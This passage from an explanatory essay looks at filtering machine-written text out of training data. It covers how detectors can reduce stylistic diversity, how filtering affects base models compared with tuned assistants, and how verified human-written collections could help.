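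Detectors are more likely to flag people who write like chatbots, so losing 34 of 760 human pages would matter more than losing the same number at random, which would have little effect. Suppose that a tenth of human pages are in a formal style, and the detector flags 30 per cent of those but only 1.7 per cent of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is still about 4.5 per cent, but the formal style's share of human text falls from 10 to 7.3 per cent, so the filter removes some of the variety it was meant to protect.

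A more accurate detector, such as Pangram's commercial model, would largely avoid this, although running it on billions of pages would be expensive.

Filtering would also do more for the next base model than for the next assistant. In the earlier model of repeated training, raising the human share of each new corpus from 76 to 94 per cent would raise the corpus's variance from 86 to 97 per cent of the human level. Preference tuning would still halve that variance, so the assistant's would rise only from 43 to 48 per cent.

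Developers could instead set aside new text that they know people wrote, such as transcripts of unscripted conversation or essays written under supervision. Paying people to write isn't enough, because they may use chatbots, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected when they tried to collect human metaphors. A verified collection would be small compared with a web crawl, but it could supply the few thousand human examples that fine-tuning needs as a target. It would have to include many kinds of writers and situations, because a model trained to match a narrow group of people would learn only that group's range of styles.
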